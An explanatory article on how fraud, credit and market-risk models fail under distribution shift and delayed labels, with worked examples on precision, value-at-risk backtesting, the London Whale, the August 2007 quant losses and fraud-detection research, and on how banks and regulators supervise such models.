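# AI in financial risk management and fraud detection: how learned models fail when conditions change, and how people and regulators supervise them

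## What the models do, and what happens when conditions change

Banks, lenders and payment companies make far more decisions about risk than their staff could examine individually, so they leave much of the first judgement to models, which are programs that use past records to estimate how likely something is to go wrong. Many of these models now come from machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. The models work as long as present conditions resemble those in the records. When markets change, or when borrowers or fraudsters behave differently, a model can keep producing wrong estimates that look normal.

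A fraud model scores each card payment or bank transfer while it is under way, sometimes within tens of milliseconds. A credit model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, meaning fail to repay as agreed. Lenders use that estimate to accept or refuse applications, set interest rates and decide how much money to hold against losses. A market-risk model estimates how much a bank's trading positions could lose over a day or a few weeks. The best-known such estimate, value at risk, is a threshold that losses should exceed only rarely, say on one trading day in a hundred.

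Fraud and credit models are now common in finance. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 58% of the financial firms surveyed were at least piloting AI for fraud detection, and 54% for credit risk modelling. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) covers a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 86% of responding British firms used AI in some form, compared with 75% in 2024. The two regulators cautioned that the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed since 2024.

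### From past cases to a decision

A fraud model is trained on a table of past payments, with one payment per row. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* groups the columns into facts about the account (its opening date, its card limit), the transaction (the amount, the time, the merchant) and the customer. These columns are the inputs, X. The last column is the label, Y, which is 1 if the payment was fraudulent and 0 if it was genuine. A credit model uses the same layout, with income and existing debts among the inputs and whether the borrower defaulted as the label. For a market-risk model, X is the bank's positions and recent price movements, and Y is the gain or loss that followed.

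Developers train a model by adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, by a measure of error they choose. They then test the model on payments kept out of training. The choice of measure matters because, if one payment in a thousand is fraud, a program that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time even though it stops no fraud.

The finished model gives each new payment, which has no label yet, a score, often a probability between 0 and 1. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities held with 13 banks. The banks relied mainly on models built from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and used neural networks mostly for fraud. None let a model keep learning after deployment, because they wanted it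 to stay stable and auditable. The model therefore stays fixed between retrainings and does not reflect changes that came after its latest training data.

A firm has to decide what action each score triggers. In the simplest arrangement, every payment that scores above a threshold raises an alert. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes a more common arrangement with two thresholds, in which the firm approves payments below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to an analyst. The firm can then make two kinds of error, approving fraud and blocking honest customers, and it may tolerate much less of one than of the other. In a test on Bitcoin transactions, Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026), in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, note that a higher threshold gives analysts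 fewer false alarms but lets more illicit transactions through. They argue that firms should set the threshold according to how many cases staff can investigate and how much risk the firm will accept, and should not treat any cutoff as permanent.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraud. The base rate, the share of all cases that are fraud, is 0.1%. The model flags 80% of the fraud, which is 800 payments, and misses 200. It flags only 0.5% of the 999,000 honest payments, but that is another 4,995. The bank's staff therefore have 5,795 alerts to deal with.

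Recall, the share of real fraud that raises an alert, is 80%. Precision, the share of alerts that are real fraud, is 800 out of 5,795, or just under 14%, so about six in seven alerts concern a customer who did nothing wrong.

The low precision is due more to the rarity of fraud than to the model. *ChequeMark* (2026) tested a fraud model on business cheques deposited after hours. The model caught 83 of 88 frauds and wrongly flagged 0.63% of honest deposits, a slightly worse rate than the bank's in the example, yet its precision was about 81%. Those figures imply that nearly 3% of the test deposits were fraudulent. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.1%, precision would drop to about 13%.

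Real base rates are often lower still. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the ECB, puts card fraud in 2024 at 0.033% of the value of payments and roughly 0.015% of their number. At the second rate, the example's model would raise about 5,100 alerts to find 120 frauds, so a precision figure means little without the base rate. Much academic work uses a public set of card payments in which fraud makes up 0.173%, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026).

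### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use the standard division, which goes by the probability that has moved:

- A change in P(X), the mix of inputs, also called covariate shift. A lender starts to attract younger applicants, though an applicant of any given kind repays as reliably as before.
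- A change in P(Y), the base rate, also called label shift or prior probability shift. Criminals get hold of a large batch of card numbers and fraud doubles, but each fraudulent payment looks the way such payments always did.
- A change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, called concept drift. A transfer to a new payee, once nearly always harmless, becomes a common sign of a scam.

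The division is less clean than it looks. Bayes' theorem, which Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, take as their starting point, ties the pieces together:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

If the base rate of fraud, P(Y), changes while the distribution of features within fraudulent and honest payments, P(X|Y), stays the same, then the probability that a given payment is fraudulent, P(Y|X), generally changes too. The odds of fraud rise or fall by the same factor for every payment, which makes a pure base-rate change the easiest kind to correct. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to use Bayes' theorem to convert each old probability into a new one once the new base rate is available.

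Such a correction can be large. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, studied Bitcoin transactions compiled by the analytics company Elliptic, some of them labelled illicit. The illicit share fell from 11.6% to 0.3%, or from odds of about 0.131 to about 0.003, so the odds of every estimate need to be multiplied by 0.023. A transaction that the model scores at 50% should now be scored at about 2%.

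A model's calibration can fail while its rank ordering holds. Rank ordering is how well the model places riskier cases above safer ones, whatever the absolute level of its estimates. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match the rates that occur. The Bitcoin correction changes only the level of the estimates, not the order of the transactions. Suppose a model gives three groups of borrowers default probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%, and then a recession doubles the true rate in all three. The order is still right, so a lender could still use the estimates to decide whom to check first, but a lender that used them to set interest rates and reserves would have undercharged on every loan.

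Maganti also attributes a fall in recall to the lower base rate, but that cannot be the cause. Recall is measured only on illicit transactions, so if they look the same as before and the threshold hasn't moved, the same share of them will score above it, however few there are. A lower base rate lowers precision instead. The fall in recall suggests that the illicit transactions changed, or it may be noise, since one period had only three of them among 960 transactions. Maganti found that the inputs as a whole had hardly changed, but a group that makes up 0.3% of the data can change completely without much effect on the whole.

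The kinds of shift rarely occur alone, as Holzinger and Colletti point out, and writers do not always agree on how to classify them. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of a change in P(X). Rising wages can equally involve concept drift if prices rise too, because the same income on an application then belongs to a poorer household with a different risk of default. Khan and Sadaoui classify holiday spending habits as changes in P(Y|X) and new criminal tactics as changes in P(X), which seems backwards by their own definitions. Their account of timing is more helpful. A shift can be sudden, as in the COVID-19 pandemic, develop gradually over years, or recur every December with the shopping season.

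### A new scam in the same million payments

Suppose a new scam accounts for 250 of the 1,000 frauds in the same million payments. The scam payments look ordinary, and the model catches only 10% of them. It still catches 80% of the other 750 frauds.

| | Before | With the new scam |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraud caught | 800 | 625 |
| Fraud missed | 200 | 375 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,995 |
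| Total alerts | 5,795 | 5,620 |
| Recall | 80% | 62.5% |
| Precision | 13.8% | 11.1% |

Missed fraud has risen by 88%, while alerts have fallen by 3%. A manager watching the number of alerts would probably attribute the fall to a quiet week. Most alerts are false alarms, so their number depends much more on what honest customers do than on what criminals do. A 3.5% rise in honest payments would hide the fall.

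This is concept drift with a constant base rate. The inputs have barely changed either, because only 250 payments in a million are of a new type, so a statistical test of the inputs has little to detect. But among the payments that raise no alert, which nobody examines, fraud has risen from about one in 5,000 to about one in 2,650.

Precision has also fallen, and the staff who review the alerts could notice that within days. But they could not tell from the alerts alone whether the model was seriously failing or fraud had become less common. If the scam had never appeared and the familiar kinds of fraud had declined by 22%, the bank would have seen practically the same figures, with about 5,620 alerts, 625 of them real.

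### Labels that come late

Telling the two apart requires labels for the payments that the model let through, and those labels arrive late. Label delay, the time between a model's decision and the confirmed outcome, runs from 30 to 180 days for fraud, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. A lender has to wait a year to learn which borrowers default within a year. Trading desks learn their gains and losses the next day, but a loss expected on one trading day in a hundred should occur only two or three times a year, so evidence about these losses also builds up slowly.

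Late labels also distort the figures a firm can compute in the meantime. Suppose the bank in the example confirms all 625 of its correct alerts at once, but after a month has heard from only a third of the other 375 victims. It then knows of 750 frauds and has caught 625 of them, so its recall appears to be 83% when it is actually 62.5%. Measured precision can be too low, because a correct alert counts as a false alarm until someone confirms the fraud. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports one case in which a detection method had a measured precision of about 17%, but a check of 20 accounts found that all were already deactivated, with case notes that pointed to payment fraud.

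When a bank blocks a payment, it may never get a label showing whether the payment was legitimate, so its own decisions affect the evidence it later has about them. Deng gives a short proof that everything a firm can observe today (all inputs, all scores and every label that has arrived) is equally consistent with all of today's automatic decisions being right and with all of them being wrong. Only an assumption about how fast risk can change rules out the second possibility. The proof is almost trivial mathematically, but it means that no amount of past data can by itself certify a model for the present.

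### Three meanings of supervision

"Supervision" has three meanings in this field. In machine learning, a supervised model, such as the fraud model above, learns from labelled examples. It is corrected using the labels, without anyone having to watch it. Inside a firm, supervision means that employees oversee what a model does, which banks often call having a "human in the loop". In financial regulation, it means that public authorities oversee the firms.

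Reviewers are the employees who work most closely with the model, examining individual cases it has flagged or referred. At the banks in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), fraud models raise alerts in real time and expert investigators follow them up. Credit models mostly support a decision that a person makes, although banks automate some small retail loans. These are the banks' own accounts, and in some cases "human in the loop" meant only that a person would explain a credit decision to a customer who asked.

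A validator is an expert, independent of the developers, who tests whether a model is fit for its use. Validators work with error rates and samples of past decisions, while reviewers work with one customer's payment at a time. In the new scam, reviewers who see only alerts won't see the 375 frauds that raised none. A validator can find that recall has dropped, but only after the labels arrive.

In finance, a supervisor is a public authority such as the ECB or the Bank of England, not a manager inside the bank. Supervisors are concerned with model risk, the possibility of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. They check whether the bank has people and procedures that can catch such a model in time, and do not judge individual payments.

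## 1996 to 2012: market-risk models, the financial crisis and the first guidance on model risk

In January 1996 the Basle Committee (now spelled Basel), a group of banking supervisors from the leading industrial countries, agreed to let banks use their own market-risk models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before a bank's depositors and lenders lose any. A low risk estimate saves the bank money, so the supervisors also needed a test to expose bad models.

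Nearly all the models of this period were statistical rather than machine-learned. A person chose the formula and estimated its parameters from past prices. But these models relied on past data just as a fraud or credit model does, and their failures are unusually well documented.

### Value at risk from 250 days of prices

Banks quote value at risk (VaR) for a set period and confidence level. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is $1.2 million, the probability of losing more than that tomorrow is 1%, but VaR does not measure how much more the bank could lose.

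Historical simulation is the simplest way to compute it. The bank applies the price changes from each of the last 250 trading days, about a year, to today's positions, which gives 250 hypothetical gains and losses. It sorts these and reads off the loss that only 1% of them exceed. Since 1% of 250 is 2.5, the answer lies between the second and third worst results. The example below uses the third worst.

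Suppose that over the past year, which was calm, the three worst daily losses on a $100 million portfolio would have been $1.5 million, $1.3 million and $1.2 million. Then the market has three bad days.

| | Three worst losses in the window ($m) | VaR for the next day ($m) | Loss on the next day ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 1.5, 1.3, 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| After one bad day | 3.0, 1.5, 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
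| After two | 3.0, 2.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| After three | 4.0, 3.0, 2.5 | 2.5 | |

VaR rises, but only after the losses it should have covered. A year later, the bad days drop out of the window and VaR falls, even if the bank holds the same positions.

A jump that happens on average once in 1,000 trading days, or about every four years, is missing from 78% of 250-day windows. When a window does include one, the jump is the worst day and barely changes the third-worst loss. A longer window would include more jumps but would take longer to reflect a lasting change in volatility.

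Banks knew they were making this assumption. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), JPMorgan used a variant that averaged the 33 worst of the last 264 days, and it stated in its annual report that the method assumed past price changes were representative of the immediate future.

### Counting the exceptions

The supervisors chose to test VaR models by counting exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeds the VaR computed the evening before. Over 250 days, a sound 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Under the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counts its exceptions every quarter over the previous twelve months, and the total puts its model in a green, yellow or red zone. The Committee's probability tables imply the following chances for a sound model and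 for three models whose VaR covers the loss on fewer than 99% of days.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Sound model (covers 99% of days) | Covers 98% | Covers 97% | Covers 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 (green) | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 to 9 (yellow) | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| 10 or more (red) | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

The zone affected how much capital the bank needed. The rules multiplied the bank's VaR-based figure by at least three. In the yellow zone the multiplier rose by 0.40 to 0.85 unless the bank could show that its model was sound, and in the red zone it rose by one, almost automatically.

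In any given year, about one sound model in nine falls outside the green zone, while a model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of falling inside it. No single cutoff avoids both errors, so the Committee chose three zones. Even a small shortfall in coverage can matter. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a model that covers 97% of days instead of 99% produces a VaR about a fifth too low.

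These probabilities also assume that exceptions occur independently, but in a crisis they cluster, as in the three bad days above. The Basle Committee acknowledged this, writing that no VaR model would be immune to a shift in market behaviour because all of them estimate future risk from past prices. It let supervisors respond more leniently to a cluster of exceptions with one common cause, though only "under the most extraordinary circumstances". A year in the green zone is evidence about that year, and Deng's proof that no amount of past data can certify a fraud model for the present also applies to trading models.

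### August 1998 and August 2007

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, used borrowed money to bet that the price gaps between similar bonds would narrow. On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on its government bonds, investors worldwide rushed into the safest assets, and the gaps widened. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes how lenders then made margin calls (demands for more collateral), which LTCM and similar funds met by selling bonds that few people wanted to buy. These sales widened the gaps further and led to more margin calls. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together LTCM's main creditors, and 14 banks put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

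Khandani and Lo's study is mainly about the second week of August 2007, when several of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the industry's history suffered record losses. Almost all of them were "quant" funds, which pick shares by formula. Their portfolios were market-neutral, meaning they balanced shares bought against shares sold short so that a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect them. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month to date.

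The funds would not disclose their positions, so Khandani and Lo built a stand-in. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better, in proportion to the difference:

weight of share i = −(1/N) × (yesterday's return on share i − yesterday's average return)

where N is the number of shares. They ran this rule on nearly all US common stocks from 1995 onwards. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% a day in 2007. A fund that wanted to keep its returns up as the opportunity shrank had to borrow more, and borrowing magnifies losses.

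On 7, 8 and 9 August 2007 the stand-in lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86%, a total of 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 volatility. It gained 5.92% on Friday 10 August, leaving a loss of only 0.43% for the week. The S&P 500 index of large US companies rose on 7 and 8 August. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Khandani and Lo reply that such events are so improbable under a normal distribution that the distribution must have been wrong. They argue that either extreme returns are far more common than it allows or volatility sometimes jumps.

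Their explanation is that at least one large fund quickly sold a similar portfolio, perhaps to meet margin calls on its mortgage investments. The sales moved the prices of shares that other quant funds held. Those funds hit their loss limits and sold as well. By Friday the selling had stopped, and prices recovered much of the way.

Khandani and Lo (2008), in a follow-up also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, checked the idea against about 805 million share trades. Portfolios built on well-known measures of cheapness, such as book value relative to share price, had been declining since July, a sign that somebody was already selling. From 8 August, the traders who normally offer to both buy and sell also seem to have pulled back. Khandani and Lo acknowledge that all of this evidence is indirect and that they could be wrong. In 2007 they had written that the professionals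 involved already knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even those professionals had seen the whole picture.

In fraud and credit modelling, this is called concept drift. The portfolios looked the same on Tuesday morning as they had a week earlier, but their risk had changed. A more sophisticated model trained on the same history, such as a neural network, would have had the same problem as a sorted list of 250 returns, because, as Khandani and Lo put it, an estimate based only on the historical record cannot reflect an extreme event that the record does not contain.

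### Traders who change the risk they measure

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, had described this weakness years before. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002), he argued that market data depend on how traders behave, so statistics gathered in stable times are a poor guide in a crisis, and that VaR rules could in some cases increase the danger. He and Hyun Song Shin called this endogenous risk, meaning risk that arises within the market from participants' own responses. Unlike a weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather, a risk estimate can move prices if it leads many traders to sell.

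Suppose ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same shares, and each is already at its VaR limit of $20 million. If volatility doubles, each fund's VaR rises to $40 million and the fund has to sell half its shares. The market might absorb $500 million of sales from one fund without much trouble, but the ten funds together have to sell $5 billion at once. Their sales push the price down, which raises measured volatility again and forces them to sell more. Each fund's estimate may have been sensible for a fund acting alone, but it left out the effect of the other nine funds' sales.

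The losses of August 2007 fit this account well. They fell on portfolios that resembled each other, with little news to explain them, and much of the damage reversed within days. Khandani and Lo support the account with a thought experiment. If many large funds bought shares with odd identification numbers and sold short those with even ones, a rapid exit by one fund would hurt all the others, even though the strategy has no economic content.

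However, traders' models can spread a shock without having caused it. Russia's default and the American mortgage losses both originated outside the trading strategies they disrupted. The spiral can also occur without VaR rules. Hedge funds were not subject to the Basel capital requirements, and in 2007 margin calls and the funds' own loss limits seem to have been enough to force sales. Investors who could wait did much better, and many long-term investors made money that month. The spiral Danielsson describes therefore seems to depend at least as much on borrowing and crowded positions as on the risk model, and this episode gives little direct support to his claim that VaR regulation itself adds to risk.

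The 2008 crisis involved both real losses and forced selling. Models of mortgage securities relied heavily on data from years when house prices were rising across most of the United States, so they underestimated how many borrowers could default together once prices fell. Those defaults caused real losses that a market rebound could not reverse. But the economist Markus Brunnermeier, whose work Khandani and Lo review, pointed out that the expected mortgage losses were about as large as the wealth lost when the US stock market falls by 2% or 3%, which is not rare. He attributed the scale of the crisis to amplification, in which falling prices weakened borrowers' balance sheets, lenders demanded more collateral, and the forced sales lowered prices again.

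To model this, a bank would need to know what other firms held and how much they had borrowed, which firms keep secret. Knowing the danger doesn't remove the incentive to borrow, because a fund that doesn't cut its borrowing when everyone else does will earn more. The same concern now applies to firms that rely on similar AI models.

After the crisis, the Basel Committee added a stressed VaR, calculated from a period of market turmoil, to the ordinary one. This addresses the problem of estimating risk from calm periods, but the stressed VaR still relies on past data.

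### The first broad guidance on model risk

The backtest covered only one kind of model. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, set out their expectations for all models in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. This guidance, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number, was the main American standard until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it in 2026.

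SR 11-7 defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition includes methods whose inputs are partly or wholly expert judgement, as long as the output is quantitative. VaR calculations, credit scores and fraud scores all qualify, whether or not they use machine learning.

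In this guidance, the agencies attribute model risk mainly to errors in a model and to misuse of a sound one. They count it as misuse when a bank keeps using a model outside the environment it was built for, which can happen unnoticed when markets or customers change. Model risk therefore included distribution shift from the start, though the guidance doesn't use the term.

Validation has three core elements:

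- Evaluation of conceptual soundness: whether the design, the assumptions and the data suit the purpose. Validators vary the inputs, including to extreme values, to find out where the model breaks down.
- Ongoing monitoring: whether the model still works as intended as products, clients and markets change. This includes comparison with alternative models and a record of overrides, the cases in which staff set the output aside. If overrides are frequent, or regularly improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.
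- Outcomes analysis: whether the estimates match what happened. Backtesting belongs here. For VaR, the agencies want banks to look for clusters of exceptions as well as count them.

Under the guidance, banks should use early-warning measures when outcomes take a long time to arrive. They should also keep validating their models in good times, when estimates of loss tend to become too optimistic.

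The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve and OCC guidance is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These challengers need the right incentives, so they should be separate from the developers and should not gain from approval. They also need the competence to understand the model and enough influence that their objections lead to action. The agencies warn against leaving the job to the model's users, who seldom question a result that favours them.

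### The London Whale

Less than a year later, JPMorgan adopted a model that failed on nearly all of these points. The bank's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of surplus deposits. Part of the office, in London, traded credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against companies defaulting. Its trades were so large that they moved the market and became known as the "London Whale". They lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

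The credit markets were fairly quiet at the time, so the model's failure was not caused by a sudden change in conditions. There was also a warning in January 2012, when the old VaR model showed the office over its $95 million limit and the whole bank exceeded its own limit for four days. Managers temporarily raised both limits while the office waited for a new model. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the new model put the office's VaR for 27 January at $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old model for the same positions.

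The developer, Patrick Hagan, worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model before. He told the investigators that he felt rushed by the head of the trading operation, who in December had proposed cutting the office's risk-weighted assets by $13 billion. Risk-weighted assets determine required capital, and more than half of the reduction was to come from changing models. Hagan had predicted in his write-up that his method would give higher VaR figures, and he was astonished when the investigators told him that it had halved them.

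JPMorgan's review group found problems, including that staff typed data into spreadsheets by hand. It asked for action plans but set no deadlines, and it approved the model on 30 January. Nobody completed the plans. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time it did only limited backtesting because the office lacked the data for more. Calculation errors discovered later had probably halved the volatility the model used.

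The bank also left the limit at $95 million, so halving the measured VaR had much the same effect as doubling the limit to $190 million. By the end of March the portfolio's net face value had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion. On 6 April the new model produced a VaR of $68 million, while the old one would have produced $192 million.

JPMorgan denied changing the model to let the traders take more risk, and maintained that the old one was too conservative. In support, Hagan explained that the bank should have seen losses beyond its 95% VaR on 12 or 13 days a year, but had seen none in the previous year. If the days were independent, the chance of that would be about three in a million. This is good evidence that the bank's overall VaR was too high for that year's conditions, but not that the right figure for one fast-growing portfolio was half the old one. No one at the bank seems to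 have asked why the two models differed so much.

A second warning came from the bank's comprehensive risk measure, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a very bad year. In late February it stood at $6.3 billion for the credit portfolio, more than triple its level seven weeks earlier. The office's chief market-risk officer wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage", but the bank's own model experts traced the latest jump to the traders' new positions. The figure came so close to the eventual loss partly by luck, since the measure is not a forecast.

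Competence was the least lacking of the three conditions for effective challenge, since the reviewers spotted several of the defects before the model was approved. They lacked influence, and their objections did not delay the model. The incentives were worse, because people who wanted a lower risk figure had commissioned the model and the man who built it also ran it. The OCC also failed to challenge the change at first. JPMorgan had sent it copies of internal emails about the change, but it asked no questions until after the losses. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model.

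### March 2020 and the backtest today

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic brought the kind of regime shift that the Basle Committee had written about in 1996. The S&P 500 fell by 12% on 16 March, and many large banks, whose VaR windows were full of calm days from 2019, recorded exceptions in quick succession. The rules, applied as written, would have raised these banks' capital requirements during the crisis.

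Supervisors began giving banks relief within weeks. On 30 March the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the effect of new exceptions by reducing another capital requirement. On 16 April the ECB temporarily lowered the part of the multiplier that it sets at its discretion. In June an EU law allowed supervisors to disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from flaws in the model.

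Danielsson's argument supports this leniency, because a higher capital requirement in a falling market gives every bank a reason to sell at the same time. But the higher multiplier is meant to penalize banks for understating their risk, and banks that expect relief in a crisis have less reason to guard against one. It is also hard to tell a deficient model from an exceptional market. A model with a one-year data window that missed March 2020 was working as its designers intended, but its window was too short.

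Backtesting remains part of the international rules. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in effect in its current version since January 2022, covers tests of individual trading desks. Desk-level tests make it easier to trace exceptions to one faulty model, but they help little when a shock hits every desk at once.

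## The 2010s: fraud models with late labels and changing fraudsters

Card issuers began to use neural networks against fraud in the 1990s. Ghosh and Reilly described one in 1994, and other research groups soon did the same. A network could weigh dozens of facts about a payment at once, far more than the two or three that an investigator's hand-written rule might combine. But a network changes only when someone retrains it on labelled payments, while investigators can rewrite a rule in an afternoon. The labels can also arrive late, because a bank often learns of a stolen card number only when the customer reads a statement. For the next two decades, most researchers nevertheless tested their models as if a bank knew by the next morning which of the day's payments were fraudulent.

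Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2015 paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. Their 2017 paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, extended the work and is still one of the most realistic public accounts of how a fraud model gets its labels.

### Fast labels and late labels

In the system they describe, a model scores every authorised payment and investigators look into the riskiest, checking about 100 cards a day. They phone the cardholders and label the recent payments on those cards as fraud or genuine, so these labels arrive almost at once. Every other payment stays unlabelled until a customer disputes it or enough days pass without a dispute for the bank to count it as genuine. Fraud that no customer notices therefore enters the training data labelled as genuine.

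Only about 0.2% of the late labels are fraud, but the share can exceed half among the fast labels because they come from the cards that the model ranked as riskiest. For the same reason, the fast labels include few ordinary payments and few frauds of kinds that the model does not yet flag. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* argues that a delay unrelated to the model only makes a performance estimate out of date, but that the estimate becomes biased when the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive.

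The usual practice was to pool all the labels and train one model on them. With a week's delay, that mixes the labels from 700 investigated cards with about 1.5 million late ones, which swamp them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained two models, one on 15 days of fast labels and the other on the eight most recent days of late ones. Both were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. They then averaged the two probabilities:

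fraud score = ½ × (probability from the fast-label model) + ½ × (probability from the late-label model)

The two models' scores are averaged with equal weights, so a payment that gets 0.9 from the first and 0.6 from the second scores 0.75. Investigators see only the very top of the list, so a payment usually needs a high score from both models to reach them. Picking the best weights for each day with hindsight hardly improved the results.

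The data covered 76.6 million online payments by European cardholders. The paper gives the time span as three years, but the payments come from 432 days in two stretches between September 2013 and May 2015. These are the results for the second and longer stretch:

| Labels used for training | Share of alerts that were fraud | Compromised cards found per 100 checked | Chance that a fraud outscores a genuine payment |
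|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and late, separately, then averaged | 77% | 37 | 94% |
| Fast only | 73% | 32 | 87% |
| All labels from the past week, as if known at once | 63% | 30 | 96% |
| Fast and late, pooled | 61% | 25 | 91% |
| Late only | 57% | 25 | 94% |

Separate training raised alert precision from 61% to 77%, and from 54% to 75% in the first period. Counting compromised cards is closer to what investigators experience, because thieves often use one stolen card several times. By that count, the same 100 checks a day found 12 more cards, an increase of about half.

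The third row describes an ideal that no bank can reach. It differs from the last row mainly in the age of the labels, so a week's delay seems to have lowered precision by about six points. Yet the model trained only on the fast labels beat this ideal by ten points, although it had far fewer labels, so their freshness cannot be the main reason for the gain. Training on the kind of suspicious payment the model would later have to rank probably helped more.

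The last column shows that a model trained almost entirely on suspicious payments is poor at sorting all the others. This matters for scams like the one in the earlier example, whose payments looked ordinary and raised few alerts. Such a scam would produce few fast labels, so the combined model would have to learn about it mostly from customers' complaints, which arrive weeks later.

### How much the fraud changed, and what could not be corrected

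To measure concept drift in real payments, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also compared a model trained once at the start with one retrained every day on late labels. With a 15-day delay, the frozen model found 23 compromised cards per 100 checked in 2014 and 2015, and the retrained one found 24. In the 2013 data, they found 20 and 24. (One sentence in the paper reverses the comparison.) The researchers take this as proof of drift, but the difference in the 2014 and 2015 data was only one card per 100 over ten months. Either the fraud changed slowly, or retraining on stale labels helps little. The combined model found 38 in both periods, so investigators' feedback helped far more than daily retraining without it.

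They then created sudden changes by joining nonconsecutive months. Across ten such streams, the share of compromised cards among those checked fell after the break by 7.7% for the combined model and by 12.5% for the model with late labels only. These were changes between two ordinary months, not the arrival of a new kind of crime.

When a selection process distorts training data, the standard statistical correction is to give more weight to the cases that were least likely to be selected, so that the sample resembles the whole again. Here the correction reduced the fast-label model's alert precision from 73% to 68% in the longer stretch and to 59% in the shorter. The payments most likely to be selected were also the most likely to be fraud, so the correction gave less weight to the examples that investigators needed the model to learn from. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead drew a sample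 from payments above €500, so that selection depended only on the amount, the same correction worked.

A bank could avoid the distortion by having investigators check some payments at random. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered this unrealistic because every random check takes time away from checking a risky card. *FAA Framework* (2025), on language models in card-fraud investigations, describes random sampling as crucial for finding fraud patterns that existing models miss. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, 100 random checks a day would find one fraud every five days on average. If a new scam accounts for 250 payments in a million, they would find one case of it every 40 days. Random checks give an unbiased estimate of what a model misses, but at that scale they are too slow to give early warning of a new scam. This is one reason for the later interest in monitoring models without labels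 during what *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls the blind period.

### A dark market closes

The best-known public example of a sudden change comes from Bitcoin. In 2019 the analytics company Elliptic released records of 203,769 transactions, which Weber, Weidele and colleagues used to test several models in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019). Elliptic had labelled 4,545 transactions as illicit, because they came from sources such as scammers and ransomware operators, and 42,019 as licit. The rest had no label. The records form 49 snapshots about two weeks apart, each covering less than three hours. Weber and colleagues trained the models on the first 34 snapshots and tested them on the last 15.

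They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The random forest had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 67.0%, which gives an F1 of 0.788. The two basic graph neural networks scored lower, at 0.628 and 0.705. These networks combine the facts about each transaction with those about the transactions that sent it money or received money from it. The researchers had hoped for better results because launderers pass funds along chains, so the links between transactions ought to be informative.

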